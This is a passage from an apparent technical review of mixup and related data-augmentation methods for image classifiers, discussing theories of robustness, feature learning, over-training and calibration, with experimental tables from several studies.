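Erichson and colleagues prove a similar bound for NoisyMix. Its loss is approximately at least the sum of an adversarial loss, a consistency term and further penalties. They take this as a sign that NoisyMix favours robustness to common corruptions. Yet in their experiments, adversarial training, which minimises an adversarial loss directly, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by seven points. Mixup raised ImageNet-C accuracy by the same amount, but gave little resistance to PGD attacks on CIFAR in tests by Lim and colleagues.

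Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, and a milder version might do less harm to corruption accuracy. But a low adversarial loss is not enough to make a network robust to corruptions. The size of the guaranteed radius also suggests this. A corruption that makes a linear model misclassify an image must push it across the decision boundary, and the bound at $\alpha = 1$ covers only a third of the distance to that boundary.

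The directions of the penalties offer a better explanation than the bound. Lowering an image's contrast moves it towards a uniform grey, and the average of many varied photographs is also close to one. $R_1$ measures how fast the loss rises as an image moves towards the average image, so it is nearly a direct penalty on sensitivity to lower contrast. This fits mixup's large gains on that corruption.

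$R_2$ fits the frequency account in a similar way. Photographs differ from each other mainly in their broad areas of light and dark, so the covariance gives low spatial frequencies the most weight. Mixup should then help with fog more than with fine-grained noise. This matches mixup's small gain on noise in CIFAR-100-C but not its large gain on noise in ImageNet-C.

A direct test would be to train a deep network on the ordinary loss plus $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, without blending any images, and measure its corruption accuracy. If that network gained much less than mixup on ImageNet-C, the benefit would have to come from the long steps between images that the expansion leaves out. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained small models on the approximate loss, but only on the two-moons dataset.

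## Explanations from learned features, and cases where mixing fails

Gradient penalties describe how a network trained with mixup behaves close to its training images. They don't explain which parts of an object the network learns to recognise, and they can't show what happens when a blend of two images resembles a third class, so that its averaged label is wrong.

### Learning one feature or two

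Either the nose or the tail is enough to recognise an aeroplane. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, analyse a data model based on this idea, which they take from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. Each of $k$ classes has two features, $v_{i,1}$ and $v_{i,2}$. All features are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. An image consists of patches, and each patch contains either one feature plus noise or noise alone. A feature's strength is its total over all patches. There are two kinds of image:

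- In multi-view images, the great majority, both features of the correct class have a strength of at least 1. Features of other classes may also appear, with a strength of at most 0.4.
- In single-view images, only one feature of the correct class has a strength of at least 1. The strength of the other is about $k^{-0.1}$.

The network is a small convolutional one that suppresses weak responses. Suppose it cubes each response, and that before training it happens to respond to noses with a strength of 0.2 and to tails with 0.1. The slope of a cube grows with the square of the response, so the nose response at first grows four times as fast. Once noses alone give aeroplanes a logit of 6, against 0 for the only other class, the network assigns them a probability of 99.8%. The remaining error is too small for it to learn much about tails, so an aeroplane that shows only its tail still gets a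 probability of about 50%.

Li and colleagues measure how well the network has learned feature $l$ of class $i$ by adding up the positive dot products between the feature and the filters $w_{i,r}$ for that class:

$$\Phi_{i,l} = \sum_r \max(\langle w_{i,r}, v_{i,l}\rangle,\, 0)$$

They prove that, for a large enough number of classes and after enough training steps, ordinary training very probably ends with

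$$\Phi_{i,l} \ge \Omega(\log k), \qquad \Phi_{i,3-l} \le \frac{1}{\text{polylog}(k)}$$

for one of the two features $l$. The first expression means at least a constant times $\log k$, and polylog$(k)$ is a power of $\log k$. The network learns one feature well and the other hardly at all, so it misclassifies nearly half of the single-view test images. If augmentation sometimes removes one feature, as cropping or masking might, the network learns both and classifies these images correctly.

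Mixing does not have this effect in the model. A blend that is 80% aeroplane weakens the nose and the tail equally, and the network can make up for it by responding more strongly to noses. The theorem for mixing concerns the sum of the two features, $\Phi_i = \Phi_{i,1} + \Phi_{i,2}$:

$$\Phi_i^{\text{mix}} \ge \frac{0.6}{0.6 - C_2 - C_3}\,\Phi_i^{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $C_2$ is the strength that the correct features lose, and $C_3$ is the strength that features of other classes gain. For the 80% blend, both are about 0.2, which gives a factor of three. Stronger responses improve accuracy on images with more noise in the patches without features, but don't change it on images like the training images.

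The theorem requires $C_2 + C_3$ to be below 0.6, so the labelled image must make up roughly 70% of the blend. In the version of mixup that keeps the first image's label, about half of all blends at $\alpha = 1$ contain less than this. The number of classes is also a problem, because the "missing" feature of a single-view image still has a strength of about 0.63 at $k = 100$ and only falls to 0.1 at ten billion classes.

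The next table gives clean accuracy in per cent from the experiments of Li and colleagues. CutOut masks a square of the image.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100: VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Tiny ImageNet: VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 73.8 | 50.7 | 62.3 |
| CutOut | 66.9 | 77.6 | 54.6 | 64.6 |
| Random cropping | 69.3 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Mixup | 67.4 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
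| Cropping and mixup | 71.4 | 79.6 | 58.9 | 68.1 |
| CutMix | 71.5 | 79.2 | 59.1 | 68.2 |

Combining removal and mixing works best, as the theory predicts. But mixup alone raises clean accuracy by two to four points, even though the theorem predicts no change unless the test images are noisier than the training images. The experiments don't measure how many features the networks learned or how well the networks perform on noisy images.

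In experiments by Erichson and colleagues, CutMix lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C by 17 points. This contradicts the theory, in which CutMix both removes and mixes features and should make a network more robust to noise. The reason may be that the theory's model adds its extra noise only to patches without features, while Gaussian noise covers the whole image.

Researchers have not yet settled whether mixing can teach a network a second feature. Two other studies from 2023, by Zou and others (not the group behind MixupE) and by Chidambaram and others, analysed feature learning under mixup. According to Li and colleagues, the Zou study covers only two classes and the Chidambaram study doesn't derive test accuracy.

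An experiment in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* suggests that mixing can help. Chidambaram's group trained a two-layer network on a version of the two moons dataset with a clear gap between the crescents. After ordinary training, the network separated the crescents almost entirely by their horizontal position. With mixup, at both $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 1024$, it learned a strongly curved boundary that used both coordinates. The dataset has only two input dimensions and doesn't follow the aeroplane model, so the result doesn't refute the theorem.

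### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation makes networks more robust by leading to flatter minima. They exclude mixup from their theory because it changes the labels, and they don't test it. The theory is still relevant to NoisyMix, which uses AugMix, because it is meant to cover AugMix.

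Their argument has three steps:

1. A small change to the weights has the same effect on the output as some small change to the input. For a weight change of length $\gamma$, the input change is at most $\rho\gamma$ long. The factor $\rho$ is the largest singular value of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, divided by the smallest with respect to the input.
2. Suppose augmentation can produce every image within a distance $\gamma_A$ of the original, and the network fits them all perfectly. The loss then also stays at zero for weight changes up to $\gamma_A/\rho$.
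3. A larger flat region lowers an upper bound on the error on shifted data. The bound is the sum of the loss on augmented images, half the distance between the training and test distributions, and a term that shrinks as the flat region grows.

On CIFAR-100, the two singular values were 52.56 and 0.20, so $\rho$ is about 263. Fitting every image within a distance of 1 therefore guarantees flatness only for weight changes of up to 0.004. The first step uses a first-order approximation, so this explanation, like the gradient penalties, relies on the changes being small. The second step compares the sharpest possible minimum with and without augmentation, but training may find a different minimum.

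Few augmentations strictly meet the condition in the second step, though Gaussian noise does. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and AugMix varies it in far fewer ways, so it can't produce every nearby image. Mixup's blends lie on straight lines to other training images, which leaves almost all of the neighbourhood empty. Yoo and Yoon check only how many augmented images lie close to the original, regardless of direction.

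The table shows their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Sharpness is the average loss after random changes to the weights, so lower values mean a flatter minimum. RandAugment applies random transformations, PixMix blends in fractals and other patterns without changing the label, DeepAugment distorts images with an image-to-image network, and StyleAug changes their artistic style.

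| Augmentation | Images within a distance of 0.5 | Sharpness | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.37 | 64.8% | 41.0% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 1.87 | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 1.67 | 74.2% | 53.4% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 1.40 | 74.7% | 64.9% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 2.38 | 49.3% | 37.7% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 3.39 | 38.8% | 29.1% |

The three methods that produce at least some nearby images give flatter minima and higher corruption accuracy than training without augmentation. However, the number of nearby images doesn't predict the size of the gain. PixMix produces far fewer than AugMix but does much better. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produce about the same number, but AugMix reduces the error on ImageNet-C by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. DeepAugment and StyleAug may also score low on CIFAR-100 simply because they greatly lower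 accuracy on clean images.

### When a blend lands on another class

A mixed label can be wrong. Suppose every example is a single number, with class A at 0, class B at 1 and class C at 2. An equal blend of A and C is 1, which belongs to class B, but its mixed label is 50% A and 50% C.

The harm depends on how common the classes are and on the mixing strength. Suppose A and C each make up 40% of the training set and B makes up 20%. If mixing is so strong that every blend is half and half, the blends that land on 1 come from pairs of B with B, which make up 4% of all pairs, and pairs of A with C, which make up 32%. The average label at 1 is then 44% A, 44% C and 11% B, so a network that fits the blends as well as possible misclassifies B.

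At $\alpha = 1$, the blends of A and C spread evenly between 0 and 2, so few land near 1. The average label within 0.1 of 1 is 68% B, so a network whose output can't change within that range still gets B right. A network that can change its output more abruptly does better still.

Chidambaram's group tested a two-class version of this line, in which 0 and 2 belong to class 1 and the point between them belongs to class 2. They trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units ten times for each mixing strength. The predicted probability of class 1 at the middle point, which should be 0, was 0.16 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.60 at $\alpha = 32$ and 0.65 at $\alpha = 128$. The last value is close to two thirds, the average label for class 1 at that point when every blend is half and half. On a line of ten points with alternating classes, mixup failed even at $\alpha = 1$, although ordinary training also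 made some errors on that line.

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* proves that such conflicts can't occur when no training example lies on a straight line between two others of different classes. In that case, a sufficiently flexible network that minimises the mixup loss also fits the original examples.

Photographs seem to meet this condition. The group trained ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha$ as high as 1024, which puts nearly every mixing weight within a few hundredths of one half. Accuracy on the original training images stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary training. In a sample of one fifth of each dataset, the smallest distance between a blend and a real training image from a third class was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. A deep network can change its output over much shorter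 distances, so it can fit both the blend and the real image.

It may seem strange that a network can learn to classify images it has seen almost only as halves of blends. But the blends still contain the information. If $m_{ab}$ is the midpoint of $a$ and $b$, then

$$a = m_{ab} + m_{ac} - m_{bc}$$

Chidambaram's group proves that the midpoints of six or more random points almost always determine the points, even if we don't know which midpoint belongs to which pair. The proof doesn't explain why training recovers the classes so quickly.

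These results concern training accuracy, so strong mixing may still lower accuracy on new images. Guo, Mao and Zhang argued in 2019 that label conflicts, which they called manifold intrusion, lower accuracy at high $\alpha$. Their remedy, AdaMixup, trains an additional network to choose the mixing weights. Given the CIFAR results, conflicts with real images are unlikely to cause this drop. Strong mixing may instead make the task too hard for the network to fit.

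### Training for too long

Mixup can also do harm if training continues for too long. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained networks for different numbers of epochs:

| Training data | Network | Crops and flips | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all or 30% | ResNet-18 | No | 1,600 epochs |
| CIFAR-100, all | ResNet-34 | No | 1,600 epochs |
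| SVHN (house numbers), all or 30% | ResNet-18 | No | 1,000 epochs |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | ResNet-18 | Yes | 7,000 epochs |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | ResNet-34 | Yes | 7,000 epochs |

In every case, test accuracy with mixup first rose and then fell. On the full CIFAR-10, it began to fall after about 200 epochs, while accuracy with ordinary training kept improving, though mixup was still ahead for the first 400 epochs. The decline came earlier with smaller training sets and considerably later with crops and flips. On the full SVHN dataset, accuracy with ordinary training also got worse over time, so mixup isn't the only possible cause of the decline there.

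The decline may not matter much in normal use, because practitioners usually crop and flip their images. Verma and colleagues' mixup network still reached about 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 epochs.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to wrong labels on blended examples. If the true class of a blend is neither of the two classes mixed, its label is wrong. More generally, labels on blends are wrong to the extent that the true class probabilities don't change linearly between the two examples. A network tends to learn the correct patterns in its data first and the errors later, as earlier experiments with random labels showed. The network also always has more to fit, because the mixup loss can't fall below 0.45 with ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$.

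They analyse this for linear regression on fixed features. For one parameter, the solution after training time $t$ is

$$\theta_t = \theta^* + (\theta_0-\theta^*)e^{-ct} + (1-e^{-ct})\,\theta_{\text{noise}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the correct value, $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ is the error that the wrong labels cause and $c$ is the learning speed. Suppose $\theta_0 = 0$, $\theta^* = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{noise}} = 0.3$. The parameter rises from 0 towards 1.3 and passes the correct value on the way, so stopping there would be best. If $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ is −0.3 instead, the parameter rises steadily to 0.7 and more training always helps.

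Wrong labels can therefore produce the decline, but they don't necessarily do so. The general theorem doesn't prove that the decline must happen either, because it only shows that an upper bound on the test error falls and then rises. The error itself could behave differently below that bound.

A small regression experiment supports the explanation. A student network was trained to copy a random teacher network from 20 examples. With mixup, its test error fell and then rose, while without mixup the error levelled off at a higher value. When the mixing weight was fixed, the error began rising earlier for weights closer to one half, where the labels are most wrong.

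The simplest remedy is to stop mixing partway through and finish with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this prevented the decline if the switch was well timed. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late left the network with errors it had already learned. RegMixup, a 2022 method, instead minimises the ordinary loss plus $\eta$ times the mixup loss. In runs of up to 1,200 epochs, $\eta = 0.1$ delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and $\eta = 2$ behaved almost exactly like mixup.

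Liu and colleagues tested networks trained for 200, 400 and 800 epochs. Accuracy fell with longer training on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer sets of test images for the same classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise did not fall in this way, and at the highest severity it kept improving.

### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about mixup, and some make none at all:

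| Account | Stronger mixing | Longer training | Type of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalties | Larger penalties of the same form | No prediction | Most help with changes that resemble differences between training images, such as contrast |
| Feature learning | Stronger features, while the labelled image dominates | No prediction | Help with added noise |
| Flat minima | No prediction for mixup | No prediction for mixup | No prediction for mixup |
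| Wrong labels on blends | More wrong labels and an earlier decline | Accuracy rises, then falls | No prediction |

The most direct test is of training length, and its results on clean images agree with the label account. The evidence on $\alpha$ is weaker because the link between stronger mixing and an earlier decline comes from the small regression experiment, and the image experiments with very high $\alpha$ lasted only 50 epochs and measured training accuracy.

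For corruptions, mixup's gains on contrast fit the gradient penalties. Its gains on noise fit feature-learning theory, but CutMix's losses on noise don't.

The results for long training are also hard to explain by flatness. Liu and colleagues found that longer training with mixup led to sharper minima but higher accuracy on severe noise. The label account doesn't predict this improvement either. Accuracy may improve because the network keeps becoming less sensitive to small changes as it fits more blends, even while it learns wrong labels. But this can't be true of mixing in general, because Lim and colleagues found that longer training with Puzzle Mix sharply lowered accuracy on white noise. Anyone who uses accuracy on clean images to decide when to stop training may therefore stop at the wrong time for noisy ones.

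## How mixing changes confidence on ordinary test data

Training on averaged labels makes a network less confident, even on unmixed test images. Most networks trained without mixing are overconfident, so this often improves calibration, but it can leave a network underconfident. Mixup can also make the remaining calibration error harder to correct after training.

### Why averaged labels lower confidence

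With a one-hot label, a network can always lower the cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident in the correct class. Raising the predicted probability of cat from 90% to 99.9% lowers the loss on a photograph of a cat from 0.105 to 0.001. On a blend labelled 90% cat and 10% dog, the same change raises the loss from 0.325 to 0.692. The loss on the blend is lowest when the cat logit is 2.2 above the dog logit.

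A clean test image is very similar to a blend that contains a faint trace of another image. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so training on blends also limits confidence on clean images. This effect grows with mixing strength, because stronger mixing makes the averaged labels less certain.

### The first measurements

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study how mixup affects calibration. They tested several convolutional networks on STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off in ordinary training, but it stayed much closer to accuracy with mixup.

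The table gives their results for ResNet-18. Label smoothing softens the labels without blending any images.

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 10% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

Moderate mixing ($\alpha = 0.4$ on CIFAR-10 and $0.5$ on CIFAR-100) lowers the ECE a little. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 hardly changes the accuracy but makes the ECE much worse than without mixing. At least six of the ten points of ECE on CIFAR-10 must then come from underconfidence, because confidence can't exceed 100% and so overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the network's 4% error rate.

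Thulasidasan and colleagues also defined an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m),\, 0\bigr)$$

For example, a bin with 60% of the predictions, a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 adds 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054 to the overconfidence error. This error fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased, while the ECE was lowest for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Tuning $\alpha$ on the overconfidence error alone would therefore lead to the strongest mixing and an underconfident network.

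On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing with ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer network, but not with ResNet-50. Mixup also improved calibration on three text datasets, where the researchers mixed word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) because blended text would be meaningless. The benefit lasted over 1,000 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with no upward trend in expected calibration error (ECE). In Liu and colleagues' experiments on over-training, by contrast, test error did trend upward.

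Manifold mixup had no consistent advantage over mixup. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its ECE was 22% after 200 epochs and 6% after 2,000, compared with 4.7% for mixup after 200. (The paper reports an ECE of 3.5% for the same mixup network elsewhere, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.) On CIFAR-10, longer training raised manifold mixup's ECE from 4.7% to 7.7% with ResNet-18 but lowered it from 4% to 0.7% with ResNet-34.

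### Blending images without averaging labels

Mixup could improve calibration just by giving the network more varied images. To test this, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as usual but gave each blend the one-hot label of the nearer class. Without blended labels, mixup's calibration benefit disappeared on a range of datasets and networks. They concluded that one-hot labels are one cause of overconfidence.

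Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, ran a similar test with ResNet-34 and got a less clear result:

| Training | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Images only, α = 0.1 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Images only, α = 1 | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
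| Mixup, α = 0.5 | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 12.3% | 11.9% |

On ordinary test data, blending images without averaging their labels improves calibration. It roughly halves the ECE on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$ and lowers it on CIFAR-100 from 13.0% to between 8.1% and 10.5%, depending on the mixing strength. Averaging the labels as well has a larger effect, which can be good or bad. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it removes most of the remaining calibration error on CIFAR-100, but at $\alpha = 1$ it makes the CIFAR-10 network far worse calibrated than ordinary training does.

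### Why overconfidence grows with dimension

Four of the five researchers who derived mixup's gradient penalties later wrote a theory of its effect on calibration. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, study two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The inputs have $p$ dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution around $\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other:

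$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\, I)$$

The classifier estimates $\theta^*$ from $n$ training examples by a simple average and turns the estimate into a probability:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x}}$$

If $\hat\theta$ were equal to $\theta^*$, these probabilities would be exactly right. In practice, each of the $p$ coordinates of $\hat\theta$ contains a random error with variance $1/n$. Together, these errors make the squared length of $\hat\theta$ too large by about $p/n$. The errors make the logits larger but carry no information about the class of a new input. Among all inputs with logit $z$, the true probability of class 1 is

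$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-cz}}, \qquad c \approx \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2 + p/n}$$

The factor $c$ is below 1, so every logit is too large by a factor of $1/c$. Suppose $\theta^*$ has length 1 and the logit is 3, which gives a confidence of 95.3%. With 100 examples per dimension ($p/n = 0.01$), the true probability is 95.1%, so the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. With one example per dimension ($p/n = 1$), the true probability is only 81.8%.

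Mixup shrinks the estimate. If one computes the same average from blended inputs and blended labels, the result is approximately

$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx (1-t)\,\hat\theta, \qquad t = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)] = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}$$

The shrinkage comes from blends of opposite classes, whose inputs and labels partly cancel. An equal blend has a label of 0 and adds nothing to the average. At $\alpha = 1$, $t$ is one third, so a logit of 3 becomes 2 and confidence falls from 95.3% to 88.1%. With $p/n = 1$, confidence then exceeds the true probability by 6.3 percentage points instead of 13.5. With $p/n = 0.01$, it goes from 0.1 points above the true probability to 7.0 points below.

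Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove three results along these lines for large $n$, each with high probability:

- If $p/n$ lies in a suitable range and $\theta^*$ isn't too long, some Beta distribution of mixing weights gives a lower ECE than no mixing.
- If $p/n$ is close enough to zero, mixing with any fixed Beta distribution raises the ECE.
- If $\theta^*$ is long enough, the first small amount of mixing lowers the ECE, and lowers it faster the larger $p/n$ is.

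In this model, $p$ is also the number of parameters, so the third result suggests that larger models benefit more. The researchers tested this with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at $\alpha = 1$. They varied the width from 10 to 3,000 units and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. As expected, mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks and sometimes raised that of the smaller ones.

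The first theorem guarantees only that a suitable distribution exists, and the theorems don't show that a standard mixing strength will work. The correction is also limited. Because $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is at most 1/4, $t$ is at most 1/2, so Mixup can't fully correct logits that are more than twice as large as they should be. The published proof doesn't account for this limit and lets $t$ go up to 1, but its conclusion still holds because a smaller $t$ also lowers the ECE.

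In this model, mixup divides every logit by the same number, just as temperature scaling does. Mixing at $\alpha = 1$ is equivalent to a temperature of 1.5, regardless of the data. A temperature fitted on held-out examples would be close to $1/c$ and would correct the classifier's confidence almost completely. The theory explains why mixup can reduce overconfidence, but it gives no reason to prefer mixup to temperature scaling when held-out data are available.

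The same paper extends the result to data generated by passing Gaussian inputs through a non-linear function. It also covers pseudo-labelling, where a classifier labels additional images and then trains on them. Pseudo-labelling alone worsened calibration in two of four experiments with residual networks, but applying mixup in the final training stage improved calibration in all four.

### Where blends lie in the last layer

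In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) use the geometry of a network's last layer to explain how mixup affects calibration. Late in ordinary training, in a pattern called neural collapse, the last-layer features of each class gather around a single point, and these points end up equally far from one another. With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle.

Fisher and colleagues trained a wide residual network and a vision transformer with mixup on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly at $\alpha = 1$. Blends of two images from the same class gathered at the corners of the triangle, regardless of the mixing weight. Blends of different classes formed channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends near the middle of each channel. When the researchers replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the blends lay on straight lines between the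 corners.

They also calculated the optimal positions of the last-layer features, treating the features as free variables and assuming that the classifier's weight vectors already have the symmetric arrangement. The optimal feature for a same-class blend doesn't depend on $\lambda$. For a blend of two classes, it is a combination of the two classes' weight vectors that changes with $\lambda$. The calculated channels form a hexagon, while those in trained networks were often more stretched. Fixing the weight vectors in the symmetric arrangement during training brought the trained networks' channels closer to the calculated ones.

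As a blend becomes more even, its feature moves towards the decision boundary and the network becomes less confident. A small disturbance is then more likely to push the feature across the boundary and cause an error. Fisher and colleagues expect some test images to behave like slightly disturbed blends, so low confidence should coincide with frequent errors.

This explains why confidence and accuracy should fall together, but calibration also requires them to fall by the same amount, which the geometry does not ensure. Most of the networks in the study used $\alpha = 1$, the strength at which Thulasidasan and colleagues found severe underconfidence on CIFAR-10.

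### When mixup makes calibration worse

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found that mixup often makes calibration worse. They trained residual, wide residual and densely connected networks on five datasets, including photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. For birds and cars, they started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average ECE over all networks, and the last column includes ARC, their proposed remedy.

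| Dataset | No mixing | Mixup | Mixup and ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.9% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Birds | 2.4% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Cars | 2.1% | 18.1% | 2.8% |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary networks were the worst calibrated. On cars, at least part of the calibration error must have been underconfidence, because the ECE was 18.1% and overconfidence alone could not have raised it above the networks' error rate of 13.3%.

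Maroñas and colleagues argue that mixup can make confidence smoother without making it correct, because it sets how quickly labels change between two images regardless of how much the classes overlap in the real data.

They suggest that their results differ from those of Thulasidasan and colleagues because they used deeper networks, which tend to be worse calibrated. But if depth makes a network more overconfident, mixing should help more. How overconfident a network is without mixing explains the pattern better. Mixing lowers confidence in either case, so it helps a very overconfident network and harms one that would already be well calibrated. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, since mixup at $\alpha = 1$ worsened calibration on CIFAR-10 in the earlier study too.

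ARC adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the average confidence in a minibatch and the accuracy on it:

$$L_{\text{ARC}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \text{accuracy}\right)^2$$

Adding the penalty to mixup lowers the ECE on all five datasets, but adding it to ordinary training has little effect. An ordinary network often classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the penalty pushes its confidence towards 100%, as cross-entropy already does.

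### Temperature scaling after mixup

Comparing networks' calibration before temperature scaling can be misleading, because scaling takes little compute and doesn't change the predicted classes. According to Bouniot and colleagues, Wang and others found in 2023 that mixup can leave a network worse calibrated after scaling than one trained without it. Bouniot and colleagues found the same when they trained ResNet-101 on three datasets. Each table cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after scaling.

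| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 4.30% → 0.58% | 14.33% → 1.82% | 4.03% → 1.62% |
| Mixup | 2.20% → 1.47% | 5.77% → 2.58% | 5.49% → 1.93% |
| Manifold mixup | 2.13% → 1.57% | 5.34% → 3.07% | 6.56% → 2.11% |

Before scaling, mixup is far better than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets. After scaling, ordinary training is better on all three datasets.

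An example with two classes shows how this can happen. Suppose half the test images are easy and half are hard, and two networks each classify 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones correctly. The ordinary network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, so its confidence is almost 100% on easy images and 84.5% on hard ones. Its ECE is 8.2%, and dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 brings it to zero.

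The mixup network is 93% confident on easy images and 75% confident on hard ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 5%, but it is underconfident on the easy images and overconfident on the hard ones. Temperature scaling cannot reduce its ECE below about 4.9%.

Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by the same number, so it can't change the ratio between them. For correct confidence, the logits of the easy images should be 4.6 times as large as those of the hard ones. The ordinary network's logits are too large but have this ratio, so scaling can correct them. In the mixup network, the ratio is only 2.4. Mixing has offset some of the overconfidence, but it has also reduced the difference between easy and hard images, so no single temperature can make the confidence correct for both.

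Label smoothing also gives a higher ECE after scaling than ordinary training. Bouniot and colleagues quote an earlier study in the same settings that measured 1.51% on CIFAR-10 and 4.38% on CIFAR-100 for label smoothing. These results suggest that softened labels cause at least part of the problem.

After temperature scaling, mixup raises the ECE by less than one percentage point on each dataset. It also raises accuracy, for example from 74.3% to 77.5% on CIFAR-100. A user who needs accuracy may reasonably accept slightly worse calibration. But if temperature scaling is possible, a low ECE before scaling is not a good reason to choose mixup.

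### MIT and RegMixup

Wang and others proposed mixup inference in training (MIT) to avoid this loss. As Bouniot and colleagues describe it, MIT makes two sets of mixed examples and then derives the correct labels for them. Two different blends of the same images contain enough information for this if the network's output changes linearly between the images. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs for the two originals, and suppose the blends have weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on the first image. Their outputs are then

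$$f_1 = 0.8a + 0.2b, \qquad f_2 = 0.3a + 0.7b$$

and solving for the originals gives

$$a = 1.4f_1 - 0.4f_2, \qquad b = 1.6f_2 - 0.6f_1$$

The loss can now compare $a$ and $b$ with the original one-hot labels. The network still trains on blended images, but averaged labels no longer limit its confidence.

RegMixup adds a mixup loss to the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss, computed on unmixed images, rewards high confidence on real photographs, while the mixup loss limits that confidence. Because training always includes the ordinary loss, RegMixup can mix every pair of images more strongly than mixup usually does.

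### Mixing similar images more strongly

The method that Bouniot and colleagues propose, Similarity Kernel Mixup, chooses a separate mixing strength for each pair. The farther apart two images are, they argue, the more likely their blend is to lie outside both classes and receive a wrong label. They blended 10,000 pairs of CIFAR test images and classified the blends with a network trained without mixing. The greater the distance between the two images, the less often the network chose either of their classes. In another experiment, mixing only pairs closer than the median distance gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant pairs. But restricting the pairs too much lowered accuracy, so their method keeps all pairs and varies the mixing weights:

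1. Draw a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. For each pair in the minibatch, measure the squared distance between the two images' features and divide it by the average over all pairs. Call the result $\bar{d}$.
3. Compute the pair's mixing strength, $\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{\bar{d}-1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right)$.
4. Transform $\lambda$ so that it follows a Beta($\tau$, $\tau$) distribution.
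5. Average the two images and their labels with the transformed weight.

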